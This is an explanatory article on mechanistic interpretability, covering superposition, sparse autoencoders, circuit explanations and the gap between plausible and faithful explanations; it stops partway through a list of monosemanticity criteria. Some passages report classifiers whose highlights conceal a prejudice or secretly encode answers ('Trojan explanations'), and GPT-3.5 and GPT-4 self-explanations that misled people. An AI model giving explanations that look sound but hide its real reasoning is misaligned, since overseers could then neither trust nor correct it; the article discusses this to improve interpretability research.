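# Plausibility of Circuit Explanations: Monosemantic Features and Polysemantic Neurons

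## Neurons, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. This work often produces circuit explanations. A circuit explanation is a claim that certain internal parts of the network produce a certain behaviour, with an account of what each part does. The parts can be the network's own neurons or units that researchers extract with the help of a second, smaller network. Many researchers expect the extracted units to make explanations more convincing, because each unit tends to have one meaning, while a neuron often has several. Several of the terms needed to assess this expectation are disputed.

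### Neurons

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers, the activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, and its activation is that coordinate's value for a particular token in a particular text. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention blocks and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Attention blocks move information between token positions. MLP blocks work on each position separately. They multiply the incoming vector by a weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number individually, then multiply by a second matrix. A simple choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

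Researchers disagree about which coordinates to call "neurons". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word only for coordinates that the architecture makes special, as the nonlinear function inside an MLP block does by acting on each one separately. Elsewhere, one could transform the coordinates with a matrix and undo the transformation in the next set of weights. The network would compute the same thing with different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any single one to mean something. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call any coordinate a neuron, whether or not it follows a nonlinear function. The choice affects the size of circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from the values just after the nonlinear function were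 about a hundred times smaller than those built from the MLP block's outputs.

Many neurons respond to more than one recognisable thing, which makes a network harder to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite the neuron showed recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, reports one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A high activation in that neuron isn't enough to identify which of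 the four is in the text.

Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic. A monosemantic unit responds to, or stands for, one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal condition. Under its definition, a neuron is polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. The survey allows for concepts that people have no word for, so a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things could be tracking a single quantity that the observer doesn't recognise. This seems a strained reading of the neuron that responds to citations and Korean, though.

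### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features (separate properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Directions that are not exactly at right angles interfere with each other, so when one feature is present, the directions that overlap with it are also slightly active. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse (each absent from most inputs), because two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a function such as ReLU can filter out some of the false readings. When a layer has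 more feature directions than neurons, the directions cannot each line up with a neuron of their own, so some neurons respond to several features.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to represent five properties of unequal importance in only two dimensions, followed by a ReLU. When the properties were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. The reading is negative along the two far directions, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

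It is much less certain how far the findings on superposition in toy networks apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty about their own toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

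Training can favour neurons with several meanings because they can reduce the loss. Suppose a network has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two kinds, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. A method that undoes superposition would therefore not necessarily remove every neuron with several meanings.

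### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions, someone has to find them, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are or where they point. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on activation vectors collected from the model under study. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, it rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

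Each v_i is a feature, a direction of length one that is the same for every input. Its activation, f_i(x), measures how strongly that direction is present in x, and is zero for most features on most inputs. The SAE adds the same baseline vector b for every input. The last term, ε(x), is the SAE error, defined as x minus the other terms, so the equation always holds.

The dictionary deliberately contains more features than the vector it describes has coordinates. Marks and colleagues used 64 features per coordinate in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. A given x can therefore be decomposed in infinitely many ways. The assumption that only a few features are active at once makes it possible to choose one.

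Training enforces that assumption by having the SAE minimise the squared size of the error plus a constant times the sum of all the feature activations (the L1 penalty). Minimising the error alone does nothing to keep the active features few. With the penalty, a feature stays active only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and the others drop to zero. The penalty uses the sum of the activations rather than the number of active features because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a small change in an activation usually leaves that number the same, so training would have no gradient to follow. Each v_i must have length one because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. The L1 penalty is also known to reduce the activations of features that are clearly present.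 Top-k SAEs avoid this by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

This objective does not refer to meaning, so whether sparse features are also monosemantic has to be determined by observation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability. Under enough pressure to be sparse, a feature for a general property can stop firing on cases that a narrower feature has taken over, so a feature that seemed to represent a whole category has exceptions.

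One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is high and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. The feature is therefore monosemantic only to a degree, even though the researchers say they chose it because it was easy to analyse. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The feature's direction draws appreciably on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

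"Feature" has two senses. In the superposition hypothesis, it means a property that the network itself represents. In work with SAEs, it means a direction that the SAE has found. Researchers hope the two coincide, but Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A "feature circuit" is a circuit of features in the SAE sense.

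The error term also deserves some suspicion. It accounts for 1–15% of the variance in the activations in Marks and colleagues' SAEs, but even a small error in the vectors can make the model's output much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a test in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the error is also predictable from the original activation vector, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some structure in the model.

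### Circuits

One can draw a network's calculation as a graph, with a node for every unit and an arrow wherever one unit's value feeds into another's. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of the units and connections that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues, who proposed the idea for image models, often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen units. The nodes are neurons in a neuron circuit and SAE features in a feature circuit. Feature circuits usually also contain the SAE errors, which Marks and colleagues include as separate nodes so that the graph still represents the whole model. Marks and colleagues, like Arora and colleagues, count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, which matters when comparing circuit sizes.

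Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or an average value and observing what changes. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Zero is the simpler choice, but it can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces, and some of the damage then comes from that unusual state. Using the unit's average activation over a dataset avoids most of this problem while still removing the information the unit carries. For example, if half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average activation of a unit that tracks grammatical number doesn't indicate either. Researchers can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the behaviour remains.

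A finer tool is the indirect effect, which measures how much of the difference between two inputs passes through one unit. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher" a competent model gives "is" a higher probability than "are"; after "The teachers" it does the reverse. Let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The researchers run the model on "The teachers" and record the activation of some unit. Then they run it on "The teacher", but overwrite that one unit with the recorded value and let everything downstream recompute. The indirect effect is the resulting change:

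indirect effect = m("The teacher", with the unit set to its value from "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

Suppose m is −3 for the original singular sentence and rises to −1 after the swap. The unit's indirect effect is then 2, so changing this unit alone moves the model substantially towards "are". Swapping a unit unrelated to grammatical number would leave m near −3, an effect of about zero. When there is no second sentence to take a value from, the researchers set the unit to zero instead, and the indirect effect is then the effect of ablating the unit.

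Measuring each unit's effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every unit, so in practice researchers estimate it. The fastest estimate multiplies the difference in the unit's activation between the two sentences by the slope of m with respect to that activation, which can be computed for all units at once. Marks and colleagues found this estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that takes the slope at ten points between the two activation values. They then keep the units whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold they choose. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

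### What a circuit explanation contains

To judge whether a circuit explanation is convincing, readers need descriptions of the units and an account of how they interact, as well as a graph of nodes with large indirect effects. Marks and colleagues provide all of these for a harder agreement task. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although the plural "managers" is closer to it. They set a high threshold to keep the annotation manageable, and obtained a circuit of 86 nodes. They then labelled features by what they respond to or what they cause, for example as detecting the number of the subject or marking the boundary of a relative clause. Finally, they described two pathways through which the units interact. In one, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms generally. The other begins the same way, but boundary detectors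 help carry the number information to the end of the clause, where the verb is due.

A circuit explanation lists units, describes each one, and gives an account of how they interact. These three parts rest on different evidence and can fail separately. The list is calculated, a person writes the descriptions after looking at examples, and the account of the interaction depends on both. The list can contain the right units with the wrong descriptions, or the units can be well described but leave out half of what the model does. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests the list but can't test the descriptions, because swapping two of them would leave every number in the experiment unchanged.

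People can also judge an explanation by its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process the model actually used. These are the usual definitions, given in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020).

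## What plausibility means and where the claim about neurons comes from

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a model paired with a separate text generator that writes a reason for each decision. Developers train the generator on human-written reasons, so its output sounds human, but nothing in the training ties that output to the model's computation. The generator could therefore produce convincing reasons that never match how the model made its decisions.

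The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the explanation's accuracy has legal consequences. Suppose the explanation lists earlier convictions, but the prediction depends on the defendant's postcode. The judge would hesitate over a garbled explanation, but a convincing one encourages the judge to rely on the prediction, and the defence never learns about the postcode.

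Some evidence suggests that people do respond this way. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) Technical training may not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. This is relevant to circuits because most people who read circuit explanations are specialists.

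Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one, so a person's opinion of an explanation can only measure its plausibility. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong about some inputs, but one such input doesn't make it useless.

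### How researchers measure plausibility

Most established measures of plausibility come from work on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. The explanation is usually a highlight, a set of words in the text that supposedly led to the classification. Researchers either compare the highlight with one a person made or ask people how reasonable it looks.

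DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark for the comparison method. It contains seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. In one, the task is to decide whether a film review is positive; in another, it is to check a claim against source texts. The simplest score is intersection over union (IOU):

IOU = number of tokens in both passages ÷ number of tokens in either passage

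Suppose a person marks six tokens and the explanation highlights five, four of which the person also marked. Seven tokens appear in at least one of the passages, so the IOU is 4/7, or about 0.57. The benchmark counts anything above 0.5 as a match. It also scores individual tokens. Here the precision is 4/5 (the share of highlighted tokens that the person marked) and the recall is 4/6 (the share of the person's tokens that the explanation highlighted). Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is about 0.73. Some explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a passage. For these, the benchmark measures whether the words people marked tend to get the highest scores.

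People don't fully agree on what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from about 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 on the fact-checking task, although the 0.85 comes from only 24 documents. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating a single human explanation as definitive when several could be valid. One remedy is to collect several human highlights and compare the explanation with the closest one.

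A more basic problem is that the human highlights aren't about the model. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), annotators for one of the datasets, a collection of common-sense questions, had to highlight the words that justify the correct answer, but a model can reach the same answer in another way. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) says more generally that such measures compare explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. A program that copied the human highlights without consulting the model would get a perfect score.

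DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human highlights measures plausibility and can't establish whether the model relied on the highlighted words. They test reliance separately by deleting those words and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. They also check whether the words alone are enough for the model to reach its answer. These tests apply the idea behind ablating a circuit's units to the model's input.

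Despite these limits, plausibility is a popular criterion. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) systematically reviewed papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Jin, Li and Hamarneh report that 68 of the 181 reviewed papers with at least one quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven criteria. The review also describes a common, less formal practice of presenting a few examples that look reasonable, which researchers may have picked for that reason.

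### Why the measures don't transfer to circuits

An explanation can be compared with a human one only if both have the same form. People can mark the words in a film review that show the reviewer's opinion, but they can't mark the internal units that a particular network should use to classify the review.

The language model GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a well-known circuit containing 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parallel parts of its attention blocks. An English speaker could mark the names as the relevant words and explain that John is unlikely to give himself a drink, but this doesn't help anyone decide which heads belong in the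 circuit or how many there should be.

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers an automated method for finding circuits, but all the plausibility measures it lists concern the importance of input words. The most relevant is a test by Ding and Koehn that uses grammar instead of human highlights. For example, if the model predicts the correct verb after "The athlete that the managers like", the explanation should give "athlete" more importance than "managers". If the model predicts the wrong verb, "managers" should be more important, because it presumably caused the error.

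One could apply this test to the agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues found, by measuring how much each noun influences the verb through the circuit. This would show whether the circuit starts from the right noun. It couldn't check the features that detect the end of the relative clause, because grammar doesn't determine how a network should keep track of clauses.

Some artificial networks do have a reference answer. Rai and colleagues describe Tracr, a tool that converts a human-written program into a transformer, so researchers know beforehand how the transformer works. However, an explanation's agreement with that program measures faithfulness, since the program describes what the network does. Rai and colleagues also warn that a method that succeeds on these artificial networks may fail on networks that have learned from data.

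It would be easier to show people a circuit explanation and ask how convincing it is, but their answers would be hard to interpret. Most people know how film reviews express opinions, so they draw on roughly the same knowledge when they judge highlighted text in a review. They have no comparable shared knowledge of the inside of a language model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as the fit between an explanation and the user's own understanding of how the model works, and notes that this fit depends on the user's knowledge and biases. Under that definition, two researchers with different ideas about transformers could reasonably give the same circuit different scores, and a newcomer might have no basis for scoring it. The quality of the labels and diagrams would probably affect the answers too.

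### The claim in Rai and colleagues' survey

In the first version of their survey, from July 2024, Rai and colleagues write that attributing a model's behaviour to polysemantic neurons "may be less plausible". They cite Bricken and colleagues and Marks and colleagues.

The two cited studies asked people to rate how well they could understand single neurons or features. Neither tested whether people find it more convincing to attribute a behaviour to features than to neurons. The claim is an inference from the ratings, and it assumes that an explanation is more convincing when its parts are easier to understand. That assumption is reasonable, and the claim's "may be" is suitably cautious.

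The beginners' guide in the first version of Rai and colleagues' paper also gives Bricken and colleagues' ratings as an example of how to measure the *faithfulness* of a feature study. This is puzzling, because raters in that study scored their confidence in an interpretation from 0 to 3, and Jacovi and Goldberg exclude this kind of evidence from tests of faithfulness. A rater can be certain that a feature responds to Arabic script without knowing whether the model uses that feature.

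In the later version of the survey, Rai and colleagues drop plausibility as a criterion. They instead evaluate features on faithfulness, which is whether the feature really exists in the model's representation, and interpretability, which is how easily a person can understand the feature's description. They now classify the human ratings under interpretability.

For circuits, the later version has three criteria. A circuit is faithful if the model performs nearly as well with the circuit alone as it does in full. It is minimal if all its components are necessary, which researchers check by ablating some of them. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test completeness, researchers can ablate the same circuit components from both the circuit and the full model, then check whether the two still behave alike. If the full model performs much better after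 the ablation, it probably has a backup mechanism that the circuit leaves out.

Researchers can apply all three criteria without asking anyone's opinion. In this version, people therefore judge the quality of individual units and no longer the attribution of behaviour. Rai and colleagues still regard polysemantic neurons as a problem, because such neurons can confuse a person trying to label them. This narrower claim is much closer to what the ratings measured.

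### Ratings, attributions and predictions

To judge an attribution, a reader has to understand its units and consider whether they make sense as part of the explanation. Rai and colleagues quote the instructions for a rating study that tested only the first of these. Raters were instructed to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category could explain at least 80% of its strongest activations. A neuron that responds equally to four unrelated things fails this test, whatever it does in a circuit.

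A circuit explanation can be implausible even if its features are rated as easy to interpret. If the Arabic-script feature appeared in a circuit for English subject-verb agreement, readers would understand the feature but still find the explanation strange. An explanation can also be plausible when it includes a polysemantic neuron, such as the one that responds to citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. If that neuron appeared in a circuit for completing bibliographies, and the texts under study contained no dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean, readers might accept it as a citation detector. We can't tell from ratings of single units how common such cases are.

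Finding an explanation convincing is also different from being able to predict the model's behavior. Researchers can test prediction by showing people an explanation for one input and asking what the model will do on others. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) cites work in which explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people about how those models would behave. The models are old and were explaining their own behavior, so the result is weak evidence about circuits. Still, it is a reason to test whether people can predict the model as well as asking how convincing they find an explanation.

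Tests of whether an explanation helps people with a task also need care, because an explanation can help without describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when they saw sensible-looking words, so they would make better decisions about when to rely on it.

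### Is plausibility a good goal?

Researchers can distinguish plausibility from faithfulness and still disagree about whether to try to make explanations plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against trying in a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Their main examples are classifiers with two components: a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that sees only those words. Many researchers consider the selected words a faithful explanation, since the predictor provably had no other input.

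Jacovi and Goldberg show how this can go wrong with an invented film review. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, and its developers have also trained it to imitate human highlights. People rarely highlight "Iran" as a reason to call a review negative, so the selector can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then wrongly classifies the review as negative for what looks like an understandable reason, and training the system to be plausible has concealed a prejudice.

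They trace the problem to a conflict of aims and therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. People who explain their own decisions often want to persuade others that they were right, whereas someone examining a model wants to know how it reached its decision.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh object to plausibility even when explanations are reasonably faithful, because all models make mistakes and a convincing explanation of a mistake makes people more likely to accept it. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person working with the model can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. For example, suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. If the person accepts half of the model's answers, regardless of whether they are correct, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, the pair will be right 75% of the time.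 Accepting every answer raises this to 80%, but then the person contributes nothing. The pair can do better than 80% only if the explanations tend to be more convincing when the model is right.

This result applies to people who decide whether to accept individual answers, and Jin, Li and Hamarneh limit their paper to systems of that kind. Circuit researchers are usually doing something else. Another part of the argument, that human reasoning isn't the right standard for an explanation of a machine, applies more easily to their work. A network might handle subject-verb agreement by a method that no grammarian would recognise, and researchers who preferred circuits that resembled grammar could reject the correct one.

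Other researchers consider plausibility indispensable. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it a necessary condition for every purpose of explainable AI. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility because it helps people make sense of what they are told. Accuracy alone is not enough, since *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users couldn't understand technical explanations even when these were correct, and asked for concrete examples related to their care setting.

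Jacovi and Goldberg describe explanations that are faithful but useless, which they call Trojan explanations. A selector could encode its answer in the position of the words it highlights, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for one category and near the end for another. The predictor could then use the positions and ignore the words. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a model's decisions from the pattern of highlighting alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another. They note that this shows only that the predictors could have used the pattern, not that they did.

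They still don't accept that plausibility is the remedy. They think people need to understand the steps the model took, and can then decide for themselves whether those steps are reasonable. An example from Jin, Li and Hamarneh supports this view. A model that distinguishes bees from flies highlights a flower in the photograph, and a caption says the model used the flower. This is a poor reason for identifying a bee, so the explanation isn't plausible in the sense of matching what a person would say. But it is easy to understand, and it reveals a fault in the model.

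The example also suggests that an explanation can be intelligible without being plausible. People need to check and use explanations, so it makes sense to want ones they can follow, but they can follow an explanation that they find absurd. Polysemantic neurons may make an explanation harder to follow whether or not they make it less convincing. If a circuit contains a neuron with four meanings and the explanation doesn't specify which one matters, a reader can't work out what the explanation predicts, and so can't tell which experiment would prove it wrong.

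## Why one meaning per unit should make an explanation more convincing

A circuit explanation has to account for the connections between its units, and polysemantic neurons make this difficult. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them is in effect 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, the next responds to fur and wheels, and the weight between them is positive. The weight alone doesn't show whether it is there because cats have fur or because cars have wheels. The positive weight also makes a cat count as evidence of wheels, which the network presumably has to correct somewhere else.

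A weight is much easier to interpret when the two neurons it connects have one meaning each. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues examined the weights from an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one for the same orientation. The strong positive weights were arranged in the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects pieces of curve along that shape.

Five meanings per neuron was an illustration, but a plausible one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites work by Geva and colleagues that found about 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. At that rate, a connection between two neurons would have about 13 pairings, although some of a neuron's patterns may be related.

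### A chain of three units

The ambiguity gets worse as an explanation gets longer. In a chain of three neurons, each labelled with the meaning that accounts for 60% of its firings, all three labels are right at once with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, if the neurons are independent. For three independent units whose labels are right 95% of the time, the probability is 0.95³, or about 0.86.

Units that process the same text are unlikely to be independent. If the three neurons always have their stated meanings on the same occasions, the whole reading is right 60% of the time. If their exceptions overlap as little as possible, it is never right, because three sets of exceptions at 40% each are enough to cover every occasion. For the units at 95%, the whole reading is right between 85% and 95% of the time. Purer units therefore have a second advantage, because the answer depends much less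 on how their exceptions overlap, which is hard to check. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually evaluate representations of concepts one at a time, under independence assumptions that may not hold.

### When the prompt settles the meaning

The 60% in this example is an average over all kinds of text, but a reader of a circuit explanation usually knows which text the model was processing. That text often shows which meaning applies, as it would for the neuron that responds to citations and Korean in a circuit for bibliographies. Suppose the texts for some task make each neuron's other meanings twenty times rarer. The odds in favour of the stated meaning rise from 60:40 to 60:2, a probability of about 97%, and the chain of three is right about 91% of the time. The chain of purer units also improves, to about 99%, but its lead shrinks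 from 64 percentage points to about 9.

This objection is serious because most circuit explanations concern narrow tasks such as subject-verb agreement, but it has limits. If a Korean article contains citations, the prompt doesn't determine which meaning applies. A prompt also shows what the model was given but not what it has computed by its middle layers. And a reader who wants to know how the same circuit will behave on other texts needs to know the other meanings too.

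Researchers can also look for the relevant meaning inside the network. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the hypothesis that a neuron has several meanings because several circuits pass through it. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each image, they score every neuron in the layer below:

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i

The score is the product of A_i, the activation of lower neuron i, and how sharply the neuron under study, k, responds to a small change in that activation. It estimates how much neuron i contributed to k's activation on that image. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 100 lists of scores into groups, usually two, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". A new image is assigned to the group whose scores are most similar to its own. In image classifiers of the ResNet family, this method split one neuron into virtual neurons for hairy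 dogs and mazes, and another into virtual neurons for lipstick and boars.

To test the separation, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. When they sorted image patches by the scores, patches within a group were closer to one another, and further from those in the other group, than when they sorted by the activations in the neuron's own layer. The activations reflect everything in the picture, while the scores reflect only what drives that neuron. For instance, a neuron for vegetation on the horizon may fire on pictures with aeroplanes or boats, and the layer's activations differ greatly between these pictures.

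PURE supports the objection, since it shows that a polysemantic neuron can have one identifiable meaning on a given input. But no people judged the results, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed CLIP's distances are a good guide to human interpretability. Researchers also choose the number of groups, so the method would divide even a neuron that responds only to coral. PURE works only on a neuron's incoming side. The neuron passes the same kind of signal to the next layer whether a dog or a maze activated it, so its outgoing weights remain just as ambiguous without context.

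### What people prefer in an explanation

This arithmetic concerns how often a reading is right. It affects plausibility only if readers respond to something like it. The closest evidence comes from psychological studies of whether people prefer simple explanations.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That choice is sensible if the diseases are about equally rare, so in a second experiment Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single one, over a third still found the single disease more satisfying as an explanation. As a group, the students behaved as though the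 simpler explanation started out about four times as likely as the alternative.

The preference also distorted what people remembered. In a third experiment, participants saw individual aliens test positive or negative instead of reading numbers. When the single disease was half as likely as the pair, participants who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

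Clear evidence largely removed the bias. When Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had both diseases, only 17% chose the simpler explanation, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the number themselves. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* also found little or no effect of simplicity when participants were told the joint probability. The preference isn't just laziness, either. In two studies with 766 participants, *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* found that people relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency, and that relying on it was associated with slower but more accurate judgements.

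Participants in these experiments didn't judge neural networks, and it isn't obvious which kind of circuit the results favour. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, which would make three neurons with several meanings each simpler than ten features with one meaning each. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* divides simplicity into parsimony (the number of elements) and uniformity (the consistency of the relationships among them). Replacing neurons with features may improve uniformity but reduce parsimony.

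Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, later found that people prefer explanations with fewer *unexplained* causes, rather than fewer causes in total. This makes the length of a circuit less of a problem, because earlier units explain each unit in the middle. The SAE errors in a feature circuit still count against it, because they affect the output and nobody knows what they represent. The preference for fewer causes also depends on how the causes and effects are related. In an experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a strong preference for one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain, but only a modest one when two causes jointly produced a single effect. A circuit looks more like the second case, because many units combine to produce one output.

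### When simplicity is a reason to believe

People may like simple explanations for good or bad reasons. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the two using a distinction from the philosophy of science. Explanatory virtues are properties that reliably indicate truth, whereas explanatory values are whatever properties scientists prize in practice. The distinction is useful because mechanistic explanations can conflict without either looking wrong. The paper cites two groups who studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and reached seemingly valid explanations with incompatible mechanisms.

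Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity as a virtue and describe three ways to measure it, which may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, conciseness is the length of its description in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They have doubts about parsimony because it counts an intricate object and a plain one as one entity each. It would therefore count the polysemantic neuron that responds to citations and three other kinds of text the same as a unit that responds only to citations, even though the neuron's description is about four times as long.

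Another of their virtues gives a better reason to want fixed meanings. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit evidence that contradicts it. Formally, an explanation E has this virtue if no small edit would increase

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Suppose an explanation labels a neuron as a citation detector, but ablating the neuron doesn't make the model's bibliographies worse. If the neuron has four other meanings, a researcher can keep it in the circuit and say that one of those was responsible. Three neurons with five meanings each allow 125 versions of the explanation. A unit with one meaning can't be reinterpreted this way, so an explanation that uses it and survives the experiment deserves more confidence.

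But a neuron circuit can get the same benefit if researchers state in advance which meaning applies. A feature's label can also be too simple. "Arabic script" is a short description of the feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, but it leaves out the other text that weakly activates the feature. The formula favours the short label only if the words saved outweigh the accuracy lost. A reader who sees only the strongest examples would not know that any accuracy had been lost.

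### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

The argument for features assumes that people agree on what it is for a unit to have one meaning. They don't, according to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It identifies five criteria in current research. A unit may count as monosemantic because it

- fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- reliably detects a particular concept;
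- has a short description in ordinary language;
- plays a single causal role in the model's computation; or
- can't be split into smaller components.

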